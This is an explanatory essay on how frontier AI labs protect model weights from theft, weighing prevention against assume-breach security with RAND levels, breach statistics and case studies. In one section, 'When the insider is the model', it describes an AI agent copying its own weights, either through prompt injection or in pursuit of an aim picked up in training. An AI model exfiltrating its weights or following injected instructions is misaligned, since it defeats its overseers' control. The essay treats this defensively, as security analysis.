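# Assume breach or prevention first: how frontier AI labs should protect model weights

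## What is being protected, and what do the two approaches say?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training, and they determine nearly everything the model can do. Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), mostly keep their weights secret. Criminals and foreign intelligence services have good reasons to want a copy, and security specialists disagree about how labs should defend against them.

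The prevention-first approach holds that labs should focus first on keeping attackers out by hardening systems, tightly controlling access and isolating the machines that hold the weights. The other approach, known as assume breach, starts from the premise that an attacker is already inside or will be, so engineers should build systems that limit, detect and survive an intrusion. People in computer security have long had this debate about every kind of data. Model weights change it somewhat because a copy is so valuable to whoever gets it and nobody can take it back.

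### Why a copy is enough

A language model works by arithmetic. A program turns the user's text into numbers, multiplies and adds them together with the weights in a fixed order to predict the next fragment of text, then repeats the process for the fragment after that. This arithmetic doesn't depend on the lab that trained the model, so anyone with the weights, a program that performs the operations in the right order and enough computing hardware has the same model.

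*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, compares the weights to a single computer file and treats access to them as functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself. This is right about using the model but slightly overstated otherwise, because the thief doesn't get the training data or the know-how for building the next model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American policy research organisation RAND, names two things a thief still needs: computing power to run the model, and its architecture, meaning which operations it performs in which order. By the estimate RAND used, the computing power cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). A thief who wanted to serve millions of users would still need a data centre. Many employees have to know the architecture, an engineer can memorise it,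 and a thief might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. Training from scratch had reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. All of these are 2024 figures.

A thief with a copy of the weights also escapes the lab's supervision. When somebody misuses a model over the internet, the lab can see the requests and close the account. Anthropic did so with accounts that had misused its model Claude, some in ways that could have supported biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A lab cannot do this when a thief runs the weights on his own machines. The stolen model would still be trained to refuse certain requests, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, places many safeguards in the weights themselves. But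 whoever holds the weights can alter them until the model stops refusing.

### How large the file is, and where the copies are

People outside the labs estimated that frontier weights took up terabytes in 2024; OpenAI had not published the size of GPT-4. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. Engineers can halve that by rounding every weight to one byte, with some loss of quality. RAND expected models to grow substantially and considered their size an advantage for the defender, since a large file is harder to copy without anyone noticing.

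A defence that relies on the large size of model weights does not protect a lab's other secrets. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a conference talk on data centres and weights, pointed out that an algorithmic secret, a trick that makes training work better, can be a couple of lines of code.

A lab cannot lock its model weights away because it uses them constantly. RAND lists five settings in which weights need protection. During training, a cluster of chips holds the weights and periodically saves copies. Researchers load trained models for experiments such as fine-tuning, which means further training on a narrower task. Staff use models internally, sometimes before public release. Inference servers, the machines that answer customers' requests, must hold the weights in memory wherever they are located. In on-premises deployment, a separate organisation runs the model on its own equipment.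 Much of the hardware belongs to cloud companies, so a lab also depends on those companies' guards and administrators.

Copies of the weights also end up in places that are harder to defend. According to Thiergart, some were still on researchers' own laptops as of May 2025, though she expected labs to reduce this. A forgotten copy matters a great deal because an attacker needs only one. This is why there is interest in a weight enclave, an isolated part of the network that is the only place where systems may read the weights directly. Other machines send it questions and receive answers without ever handling the file.

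### Attackers and security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists and frontier lab staff. They sorted attackers into five categories by operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and listed 38 ways of getting at weights, from cracking passwords to bribery to armed break-in. They then asked the experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method would be for each category against an average technology company. From these ratings they built five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each matched to a category of attacker. A defence against a method is generally first included at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on that method. The researchers adjusted the levels after further rounds of consultation.

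| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some measures that first appear there |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and hackers who aim at nobody in particular | Multifactor login, access logs, basic incident response |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Weights only on servers, logs of all sensitive interactions, funded rapid incident response |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make copying hard, automated anomaly detection, decoy systems to lure intruders |
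| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state-backed groups, which can mount over 100 a year | Hardware limits on output rate, confidential computing (hardware protection of data in use), staged attempts to steal the weights |
| SL5 | OC5: the handful of operations that the most capable states put first | A completely isolated network for stored weights, eight independent layers of security |

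RAND defines a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that "can likely thwart" its attackers, but a system at SL5 only as one that could plausibly be claimed to do so. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was impossible to achieve at the time and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

Labs do not publish their own security levels, so the estimates come from outsiders. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want American labs to have the option of SL5 within three years. In May 2025 she estimated that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, that a few advanced ones might have started on SL4, and that some were much lower. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay written after April 2026, put the frontier companies broadly at SL3. It credited Anthropic with some SL4 measures, including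 binary allowlisting, which lets only approved programs run, and a limit on outgoing bandwidth. Anthropic enforces that limit in the network, while SL4 calls for enforcing it in hardware.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) does not grade the industry, but it describes uneven security commitments. Some developers have committed to protecting weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which is effectively SL3, while others have made no public security commitment.

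These are informed guesses, and a single grade for a whole company may mislead. RAND cautions that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another, and that an additional, less secure copy of the weights can undo an otherwise thorough system. A lab might deserve SL4 for its inference servers and SL1 for one neglected storage bucket. Still, if SL3 is about right, then by definition the labs could not count on stopping a foreign intelligence service that made a serious attempt.

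### The five functions, and where each approach sits

The standard way to divide up security work comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its Cybersecurity Framework sorts the work into five functions (an edition of 2024 added a sixth, govern, for policy and oversight from the top). Applied to weights, they look like this:

- **Identify:** know which copies exist, who can read them and what threatens them.
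- **Protect:** keep attackers away from them, by access control, encryption, prompt software updates and so on.
- **Detect:** find the signs of an intrusion.
- **Respond:** confirm the intrusion, stop it, investigate and report it.
- **Recover:** restore what the attack damaged.

Recovery, the last of these, fits weights badly. A hospital whose files an extortionist has encrypted can recover by restoring its backups. If someone copies a lab's weights, the lab still has its own copy, so it has nothing to restore. Recovery planning for weights therefore means preparing to reduce the harm others can do with the stolen copy.

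The prevention-first approach puts most of its weight on protect, with identify as the groundwork, while assume breach shifts effort towards detect, respond and recover. The match is loose, because some of the measures that assume breach values most also fall under protect. Examples are dividing a network into compartments, so that a foothold in one gives an intruder nothing in the next, and egress limits, which cap how much data of any kind can leave a protected system in a given time. Both help only once somebody has got in. Adding up a lab's spending on protection therefore doesn't show which approach it follows, and would probably overcount prevention.

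Every serious programme combines the two approaches. Even SL1, the level meant to stop amateur attackers, includes logs, backups and a basic ability to respond to incidents. RAND's key theme for SL3 is preventive: shrinking the attack surface, meaning all the points where an attacker could try something. Its next point is that defenders at this level must assume attackers have unexpected access or capabilities, because they are insiders, know of unpublished software flaws or have studied the system longer than its developers have.

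The mix of controls changes at higher security levels. In the overview of the five levels, incident response has its own entry at SL2, covering protocols, funding and reporting, but no new entry above that. SL3 and SL4 add a good deal of monitoring, while the additions at SL5 are nearly all isolation, guarding, trusted suppliers and verified hardware. Each level keeps all the controls of the ones below, so a lab at SL5 would still have its response team. But RAND excluded planning to mitigate harm after a model is stolen from the report's scope. A lab that followed only the security levels would therefore have a detailed plan for protecting its weights but almost none for limiting the harm after a theft.

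So the two approaches disagree about what to build first and where the next engineer should go. The choice depends partly on how capable one thinks the attackers are. The experts RAND consulted agreed closely about what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about the highest levels. Some held that the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, and others that no system could be a significant hurdle for an OC5 operation. A lab that agrees with the first group has good reason to finish hardening its systems before it does much else. For a lab that agrees with the second, more hardening adds little protection, and detecting intruders looks like a better use of money, unless such capable attackers can also avoid detection.

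People also disagree about how much disruption is justified to protect weights. Some of the same experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access is cut to roughly the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. They also argued heatedly about limiting the output rate of systems that can read the weights. Supporters considered such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while opponents thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate users.

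### Zero trust

Zero trust is an architecture and is distinct from "assume breach", though people often use the terms interchangeably. In an older style of network, a computer inside the office was trusted and could reach much of the company's data. A zero-trust network does not grant access based on location. For every request, it checks the person's identity, the state of the device and the need for the data.

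Suppose a thief has an engineer's password and connects an unrecognised laptop in the office. Under zero trust, the laptop fails the device check and the thief is denied access. This makes zero trust a preventive control, which a lab that put prevention first would also want. RAND lists zero trust under access, permissions and credentials and requires it from SL1 to SL4, with each level set at a higher stage of a maturity scale published by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cyber-defence agency.

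Assume breach is a premise about the attacker, and it leads to cases in which the checks on identity, device and need have all passed. Suppose a thief controls an engineer's approved laptop while she is logged in and doing work that needs the weights. The remaining questions are how much the thief can take before somebody notices, who that person is, and what they have the authority to shut down. A zero-trust design limits the damage here because the engineer's access reaches only what her work requires, and designers of such systems commonly start from the premise that the network is hostile. But a lab can complete a zero-trust programme without rehearsing an incident or writing a plan for a stolen model.

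### The public record of theft

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one case, arguably two, of a leading model leaking irreversibly. The first was Meta's LLaMA, which appeared online in March 2023. The second was a Mistral model that performed nearly as well as GPT-4, and the company's chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. As far as is publicly known, both models were leaked by people who had received them legitimately, which may be why the 2026 report does not count them as thefts.

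As of late November 2026, no confirmed theft of model weights from a frontier lab seems to have become public, though several incidents came close. In April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's restricted model Mythos Preview, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, but the group gained use of the running model, not a copy of its weights. In July, Hugging Face, which hosts models that others publish, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an intruder had accessed its internal datasets and credentials.

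The closest case is Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers but is not a frontier lab. It suffered two breaches in October 2026. The company said the intruders reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a reprint from Bloomberg. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, lists the unfinished model weights of a few customers among the data the intruders accessed. It is less clear whether they took the weights. They were after access credentials to resell, so the weights may have been incidental.

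Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the second breach began at an outside cloud provider that hosted the firm's research machines. From there the intruders reached Fireworks' development machines and ran their own job. A frontier lab that rents its computers has the same kind of exposure, however well it secures its own systems.

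Distillation is a different route to a model's capabilities, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers another company's model gives through its public interface. It leaves the weights where they are, but the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models rests on capabilities extracted from American ones.

On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI in letters for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to get at their weights. Alper wrote in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story on the letters, that few cases of stolen weights are known, which would allow for the older leaks.

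How reassuring this short list is depends on how often victims discover attacks and disclose them. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced, persistent groups last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A theft of weights would also be easy to miss because the lab's own copy would still be there, working as before.

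## Why plan on being breached?

The case for assume breach is older than the frontier labs. It took its present form around 2010, when the US National Security Agency, the research firm Forrester and Google all, for different reasons, abandoned the idea that the inside of a network is safe.

### Where the idea came from

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's most sensitive networks. In December 2010 Debora Plunkett, who ran the protective side, told a forum that "there's no such thing as 'secure' any more". Fox News reported that she expected the most sophisticated adversaries to go unnoticed and said the agency had to build its systems on the assumption that they would get in. Mike McConnell, a former head of the NSA, told the same forum that an outside inspection of major computer systems had found that every system of consequence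 already had an intruder who could take information at will.

The NSA rarely aired such views in public, but specialists already held them. In *Taking Heed to NSA's Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound First Step*, Rash (2010) wrote that the agency's remark wasn't really new, since good security has several layers and its designers expect breaches, though they still aim to minimise them.

Three months earlier, *No More Chewy Centers* (Kindervag, 2010), a Forrester paper, had introduced zero trust. The industry's old motto was that a network should be like an M&M, with a hard shell and a soft centre. Kindervag objected that anyone who gets through the shell can reach everything, and that some thieves are insiders.

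His main example was Philip Cummings, who worked on the help desk of a company that supplied software to the three big American credit bureaus. Cummings had the bureaus' client passwords, and a crime ring offered him $60 for every credit report. He left the job in 2000, but a laptop he had programmed let his partners go on downloading reports until 2002. They stole about 30,000 identities. The car lender Ford Motor Credit noticed the theft, which his employer and the bureaus had missed, when it reviewed its bills for credit reports and received complaints from victims.

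Kindervag's zero trust model had three rules: secure every connection wherever it comes from, give each person only the access the job requires, and inspect and log all traffic, including traffic inside the network. Monitoring was part of the model from the start, though people now associate zero trust mainly with identity checks. Forrester believed companies inspected very little of their internal traffic. Kindervag credited the Jericho Forum, a group that had earlier argued for removing the perimeter.

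Google reached a similar design after Operation Aurora, a sophisticated attack in 2009. Ward (2014), in *BeyondCorp*, explained that an attacker who breaches the perimeter can reach a company's privileged internal network fairly easily. Google therefore got rid of its privileged network. It moved internal applications onto the internet and, as Osborn, Beyer and Saltonstall (2016) described, wrote access rules that ignore the user's location and network. The change took a lot of work, even for Google. Google's *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN* describes migrating in small steps, building tools to diagnose why someone was denied access, and running an internal publicity campaign.

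Microsoft applied assume breach to testing. Its *Red Teaming* (2014) announced a paper on how the company simulates real attacks on its cloud services. A full-time red team attacks live production systems, and a blue team has to notice and respond. This tests whether the people watching the alarms would catch an intruder, which a hardening checklist cannot do. *Updated Microsoft Cloud Red Team White Paper* (Shinder, 2016) also concluded that customers might consider devoting more of their resources to detecting and responding to breaches of their most valuable assets, relative to trying to prevent attacks.

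NIST published the standard description of zero trust in August 2020 as Special Publication 800-207, *Zero Trust Architecture*. Its premise is "assume breach", meaning that an attacker is already present on the network. The design puts a checkpoint in front of every resource, where a program called the policy engine decides on each request. The policy engine considers the person, the device, the sensitivity of the resource and any current signs of threat, and it grants access for one session at a time.

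### The argument

An attacker needs only one way in, so a defender has to close them all. Suppose a lab blocks each of RAND's 38 methods of getting at weights with 98% reliability, the methods fail independently of one another, and a patient attacker tries them all. The chance that all 38 fail is 0.98^38, or about 46%, so the attacker gets in slightly more often than not. At 99.9% reliability, the lab keeps the attacker out about 96% of the time. These assumptions are crude, since no attacker tries everything and one weakness often comes with another. But the example shows that a lab with many good defences can still be poorly protected overall. It also supports the prevention-first argument that improving each defence is worth a lot.

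Some intrusions don't look like attacks, because a thief with a genuine password passes the perimeter just as an employee would. *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) reported that stolen credentials were the way in for 16% of the 2024 intrusions investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident response firm. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reported that attackers who tricked staff over the telephone accounted for 11% in 2025. Others broke into software suppliers and used keys stolen there to enter the systems of the suppliers' customers. A trusted supplier was also the weak point in the Cummings case.

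Strong states also find or buy software flaws that defenders don't know about. Attackers entered by exploiting a software flaw in 32% of Mandiant's 2025 cases, more than by any other route. Kutscher estimated that exploitation now begins, on average, seven days before the patch comes out. A few flaws that attackers used in secret for a long time could make that average earlier than the typical case. Still, for many of these flaws, a company that installed every patch on the day of its release would have been too late.

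If a determined attacker will sometimes get in, a lab's defenses shouldn't all fail at the first entry, and one stolen password shouldn't expose the weights. This argument for assuming breach doesn't settle whether the next engineer should work on detection, because prevention can continue inside the network, for instance at the entrance to a weight enclave.

The case for detection also depends on defenders having good odds of noticing an intruder who is already inside. In principle they might, because he has to avoid every sensor and one good alert is enough to catch him. If he has to take ten steps and each has an independent 20% chance of alerting somebody, he finishes unnoticed about 11% of the time. How close real defenders come to such odds is an empirical question.

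### How long intruders go unnoticed

The longest record comes from Mandiant, whose annual M-Trends reports give the median dwell time (the time from an intruder's entry until somebody notices) across the cases its staff investigate. The figures below come from the *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) and earlier editions, some of them as reported in RSA Conference's *Under a Month! Organizations Are Detecting Threats Faster than Ever Before*, eWeek's *Breach Detection Time Is Dropping, FireEye Finds* (2015) and Google Cloud (2024). The last column includes victims who learned of the breach from the attacker, usually in a ransom note.

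| Year | Median dwell time (days) | Victims who learned of the intrusion from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | 94% |
| 2012 | 243 | 63% |
| 2013 | 229 | 67% |
| 2014 | 205 | 69% |
| 2020 (year to September) | 24 | 41% |
| 2022 | 16 | 63% |
| 2023 | 10 | 54% |
| 2024 | 11 | 57% |
| 2025 | 14 | 48% |

Better detection explains only part of the fall from over a year to about two weeks. Ransomware gangs announce themselves, so more ransomware lowers the overall median even if no company gets better at spotting intruders. Kutscher reported that in 2024 the median was 5 days when the attacker told the victim, 10 when the victim found the intrusion and 26 when another outsider told the victim. The share of victims who learned from outside has not fallen steadily. It was 41% in 2020 and 63% in 2022. In 2025, 52% of victims found the intrusion themselves, 34% heard from an outsider such as the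 police and 14% heard from the attacker.

Spies stay much longer than the overall median suggests. In 2025 the median dwell time was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans hired as remote IT workers under false identities. Cases involving one back door, BRICKSTORM, averaged 393 days. Attackers install it on network appliances that cannot run the usual monitoring software. Companies commonly keep logs for 90 days, so in more than half of the espionage cases the record of how the spy got in could have been deleted before anyone looked.

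These numbers support assuming breach because they show that capable attackers do get in and stay. But they also weaken the case for it, because detection may come too late. By Google Cloud's account, Mandiant's own red teams needed only five to seven days on average to reach their objectives, which is less than the median dwell time in any year of the series. An alert that comes after the weights have been stolen is of limited use, because the lab can't recall them. The series also probably understates dwell times, because it covers only intrusions that somebody noticed.

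### Two intrusions by states

The SolarWinds campaign of 2020, which the US government attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service, began at a software supplier. SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that administrators use to monitor their networks. The intruders were inside the company by September 2019. They planted a tool on the server that built Orion, and the tool inserted a back door into the program during the build. SolarWinds signed the result with its genuine certificate and, from March 2020, sent it out as an ordinary update. Up to 18,000 customers installed it, including those who followed standard security advice to update promptly.

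The back door stayed inactive for up to two weeks, then contacted the intruders in traffic that imitated Orion's routine reports to SolarWinds. The intruders ignored most of the victims and went deeper into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. In some of those networks they stole the keys that sign login tokens, which tell a service that a user has already logged in. With such a key they could pass as any employee.

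FireEye, a security company that owned Mandiant at the time, uncovered the campaign in December 2020, about nine months after the first poisoned updates and 15 months after the intruders entered SolarWinds. A member of FireEye's security staff had asked an employee about a second phone registered for login codes on his account, and he said it wasn't his. Investigators traced the intrusion to FireEye's own Orion server and took the software apart until they found the back door. By then the intruders had copied the tools FireEye used to test its clients' defences.

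Better hardening could hardly have kept this attack out, since it came in a signed update from a company the customers trusted. Limiting what the server could do would have helped. CISA acknowledged in 2021 that a firewall blocking the Orion servers' outgoing connections would have neutralised the back door. Detection also worked in the end, but it took a firm whose business is finding intruders and a person who asked about a phone.

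In 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China stole US officials' email from Microsoft's cloud without having to break into any victim's computer. The group had obtained a Microsoft signing key created in 2016 and used it to forge login tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let the forged tokens open company and government mailboxes too. From mid-May, the intruders read the mail of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, among them the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

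The State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 June, about a month after it began, and told Microsoft the next day. Its security staff had written their own rule to flag unusual access to mailboxes. The rule relied on a log of each time somebody opened a message, which Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium tier of its service. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts set up by the US government to investigate major incidents, found that the intrusion lasted at least six weeks for some victims. In its 2024 report, the board called the theft preventable and blamed a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft, which had left the old key in service. Microsoft had still not established how the intruders got the key.

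By then Microsoft had been promoting assume breach for nearly a decade, yet a customer found the intruders first. The case also shows a limit of zero trust, because identity checks depend on whoever issues the proof of identity, and here the forged tokens passed because they carried a valid signature. A lab that keeps weights with a cloud provider depends on that provider's keys in the same way. The case is a reason for closer monitoring but also for prevention, since retiring a key on schedule would have stopped this particular theft before it began.

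### When the insider is the model

AI labs have their own reason to plan for intruders who are already inside. They use their models as agents, which choose their own steps, run commands and use software tools to finish a task. An agent may write training code or start experiments on the machines where weights are stored, with permissions an engineer has given it.

A model does not automatically have access to its own weights, because an inference server outputs only text. The danger arises when engineers connect that text to tools, such as a command line on a machine that can read the weights. An agent with such a tool could copy the file because an outsider planted instructions in a document it read, an attack called prompt injection. It could also copy the file while pursuing its task, or some aim picked up in training, in a way nobody intended. Researchers disagree about how much to worry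 about the last possibility, but these cases look alike on the network because the login is genuine, the machine is approved and the permission is real.

A lab can watch an agent far more closely than it could decently watch an employee, since it can record every command and stop the agent at any moment. But an agent works at machine speed and a lab may run thousands of copies, so a person reading logs the next morning would be too slow. The natural response is to give agents narrow tools from the start, since most of them don't need to read weight files.

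In May 2026, Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* announced a guide for firms that run agents. The guide starts from the premise that a breach has already occurred. It has three tiers of measures (Foundation, Advanced and Optimized) and eight phases of work, covering identity, permission scope, isolated environments for agents to run in, input and output controls, and safeguards for agent memory. Anthropic warns that ordinary access controls won't stop an agent from misusing permissions it legitimately has.

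Resilient Cyber, a newsletter by a security practitioner who has worked for US federal agencies, describes the guide in more detail. It distinguishes hard boundaries, which the surrounding system enforces whatever the agent has been told, from soft ones, such as a written instruction to ask a human before deleting files. A successful prompt injection can defeat soft boundaries, so the guide puts hard ones first. It also extends least privilege to "least agency", which means limiting how much an agent can decide as well as what it can reach. An agent that needs one kind of record from a database should get a form for that query and no general access. When something goes wrong, AI systems should take notes and gather evidence, while people decide what to shut down and whom to tell.

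The guide is advice to customers. It doesn't describe Anthropic's own defences, and a reader can't infer from it which of these limits apply to the agents that work on Anthropic's own models.

### Objections

Some critics worry that assume breach gives organisations an excuse to neglect basics such as patching software and closing old accounts, since an intruder will get in anyway. There is some evidence that organisations neglect the basics, though it doesn't show that assume breach is the reason. Mandiant's investigators attribute the vast majority of successful intrusions to fundamental human and systemic failures. Microsoft itself was breached in November 2023, a few months after the email theft, by intruders who guessed the password of an old test account that lacked multifactor login. The Cloud Security Alliance recounts that Microsoft discovered them on 12 January 2024.

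Advocates of assuming breach reply that they never told anyone to stop preventing attacks. Shinder wrote in *Lessons Learned* that defenders should keep doing what they have done for decades to keep attackers out, and plan for failure as well. Mandiant's recommendations for 2026 also include rapid patching and strict limits on access. These texts support the reply, but Shinder's earlier suggestion about moving resources towards detection shows that the critics didn't invent the trade-off. Prevention has also had some success. Email phishing fell from 14% of Mandiant's cases in 2024 to 6% in 2025, which Kutscher connects with better automated controls, although attackers partly made up for it by using the telephone.

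Critics also point out that much of the advocacy comes from people with something to sell. Forrester sells research and advice, and Palo Alto Networks, which sells firewalls, distributes Kindervag's paper and later hired him. Mandiant sells incident response. Google turned BeyondCorp into a product, and Anthropic's announcement of its guide ends with an invitation to try its security product. When McConnell spoke in 2010, he was leading the intelligence business of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton.

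But the NSA and NIST had nothing to sell, and Google rebuilt its own network before it marketed the design to others. Vendors also profit from prevention: by 2010 Forrester had counted 14 main kinds of control against network attacks, most of them products meant to keep something out. The commercial interest is a better reason to doubt the numbers than to doubt the argument. The dwell-time series comes from one firm's clients, and no public agency collects a comparable one. The Microsoft case is valuable partly because its facts come from a government inquiry and don't make Microsoft look good.

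The most damaging objection may be that organisations rarely finish zero trust programmes. Forrester's *A Look Back At Zero Trust* concedes that many find the approach too hard, slow or expensive. CISA's maturity scale runs from traditional through initial and advanced to optimal, and Resilient Cyber puts most organisations between the first two stages, though this is one practitioner's judgement, without figures. Gartner, another research firm, estimated in early 2023 that fewer than 1% of large enterprises had a mature programme and predicted that 10% would by 2026. The reasons are mostly institutional: old systems that can't support modern logins, networks that were never divided into compartments, and departments that guard their territory. Intruders can look for whatever the programme hasn't reached yet, and some espionage groups already do this by targeting unmonitored network appliances.

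Frontier labs have some advantages here. They are younger than most large companies and have less old equipment, though they also grow fast and rent much of their hardware. More importantly, the weights are a small number of very valuable files, so a lab can benefit before it has covered the whole company. It can start with the systems that read the weights and put the strictest checks and closest monitoring there.

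## When should prevention come first for model weights?

The weights are a few very valuable files, so they are a good place for a lab to start both watching for intruders and keeping them out. For weights, prevention has one special advantage over detection, because a lab that notices the theft too late cannot undo it.

### Why a late alarm is worth so little

A lab cannot disable stolen weights, because they run on any suitable hardware. Passwords and signing keys are useful to a thief only while the victim's systems accept them. The owner can change a leaked password, and even a stolen signing key, like the one in the Microsoft email theft, becomes useless once every service refuses it. An administrator can also wipe and rebuild a server after an intruder has tampered with it.

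Stolen weights cannot be recalled, but neither can leaked medical records or the 60,000 messages stolen from the State Department. Weights differ because a copy is a complete working product. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a thief would face none of the reputational, legal or commercial constraints that currently encourage companies to release models safely.

A stolen model loses commercial value as newer ones overtake it, but it keeps its abilities. If a model can help someone make a dangerous pathogen this year, a stolen copy can still do so in five years. The commercial harm from a theft therefore shrinks with time more than the danger to the public does.

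An alarm prevents a theft only if defenders then end the intruder's ability to act or to send data out before the whole copy has left. Two terabytes can leave over a fast connection in under an hour, but finding the weights and gaining access to them takes longer. Defenders may therefore have days to react, though Mandiant's dwell times suggest that they often need longer than that to notice an intruder. After a late alarm, the lab can still warn others and prepare for misuse of the copy.

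The argument is much weaker for sabotage. If an intruder alters the weights or slips poisoned examples into the training data, the lab can restore an earlier copy or retrain the model, provided somebody notices. Even if the lab detects the sabotage late, it can undo much of the damage, so a lab that fears tampering more than theft has less reason to put prevention first.

### What basic hardening buys

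Most attackers don't work for intelligence services. A criminal who tries stolen passwords on thousands of companies, or scans the internet for unpatched servers, usually moves on when the easy ways in are closed. Ordinary measures from RAND's lower security levels, such as multifactor login and keeping weights off laptops, stop this kind of attacker.

Some evidence suggests that a lab can go a fair way beyond basic security without an unreasonable burden. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, it reviewed ASL-3, a set of safeguards against misuse and weight theft that it had activated in May 2025. The company said it had been able to implement these safeguards alone with a reasonable burden on its operations, but that stricter levels might prove impossible without collective action. It gave no figures,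 but it was explaining why it would no longer bind itself to the stricter levels, so it had little reason to understate the burden of security.

The claim that basic hardening stops most attackers is a reasonable but rough inference from how intruders get in, and people cite it with more confidence than the evidence supports. Much of the public data comes from firms that victims call after a breach. Mandiant can count the ways successful intruders got in, but it can't say what share of attempts a given control defeated, because a company whose login checks worked had no reason to call. Measuring that share would mean counting attempts against similar companies with and without the control. The claim also has a known exception, since attackers exploit some software flaws before a patch exists.

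Hardening also makes detection easier. Suppose a lab's monitoring raises 400 alerts a day, one of them caused by a spy, and the staff have time to investigate 40. If they can't tell which alerts matter, they have a one in ten chance of investigating the spy's. If better login checks and quick patching remove 360 of the other alerts, they can investigate all 40 that remain, including the spy's. Real security teams improve their odds by ranking alerts, which also gets easier when there are fewer false alarms. Strict rules also make suspicious activity easier to spot. On a server where only approved programs may run, any other program is a reason to investigate, whereas an unfamiliar program on a researcher's laptop is not a useful warning sign because new software turns up there every day.

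### A simple model

Let *p* be the chance that an attacker gets into a system that can read the weights, and let *d* be the chance that defenders cut him off before a full copy leaves. The chance of theft is then:

*p* × (1 − *d*)

Suppose a lab can either lower *p*, the chance of a breach, or raise *d*, the chance of detecting a breach in time to stop the theft, by ten percentage points. Lowering *p* by 0.1 cuts the chance of theft by 0.1 × (1 − *d*), and raising *d* by 0.1 cuts it by 0.1 × *p*. Prevention therefore reduces the risk more when *p* is below 1 − *d*, and detection reduces it more when *p* is above that threshold. If *d* is 0.4, the threshold is *p* = 0.6.

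| Chance of entry (*p*), with *d* = 0.4 | Chance of theft now | After ten points of prevention | After ten points of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.06 (gain 0.06) | 0.10 (gain 0.02) |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.48 (gain 0.06) | 0.45 (gain 0.09) |

Detection only works on intruders who have already got in, so improving it helps little if few do. If nearly all attackers get in, closing one more entrance makes little difference because they can use another.

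The rule depends on measuring improvements in percentage points. Halving *p* has the same effect as halving 1 − *d*, since either one halves the product. A ten-point cut does more at *p* = 0.2, where it halves *p*, than at 0.9, where it removes only a ninth. A lab that followed the rule literally would keep improving whatever it already does best until no attacker got in or none got the weights out. Real labs meet diminishing returns long before that. They make the cheap fixes first, so getting from 0.2 to 0.1 probably costs much more than getting from 0.9 to 0.8.

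Equal improvements in prevention and detection don't cost the same either. At *p* = 0.9, prevention is the better purchase only if a point of it costs less than two thirds as much as a point of detection. At *p* = 0.2, detection is the better purchase only if a point of it costs less than a third as much as a point of prevention. Labs don't seem to publish these costs. *AI Security Priorities* offers the closest substitute, a ranking based on more than 20 leaders and experts' scores of possible projects for importance and cost-effectiveness. Confidential computing ranked fourth for importance, and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights ranked eighth. Neither was among the six most cost-effective projects, but incident response playbooks ranked third on that list. These rankings are opinions about what the whole field should do next, and some of the agenda's writers work for a company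 that sells security testing to AI labs. Still, the rankings fit the idea that hardware protection is valuable but expensive.

The formula also describes a single campaign, while a valuable model may attract many. If ten independent campaigns each have a 12% chance of success, the chance of at least one theft is 72%. Adding ten points of prevention lowers that to 46%, while adding ten points of detection lowers it to 65%. However, a lab that catches an intruder learns how they got in and can close that route, which lowers *p* for the next campaign. The formula leaves out this benefit of detection.

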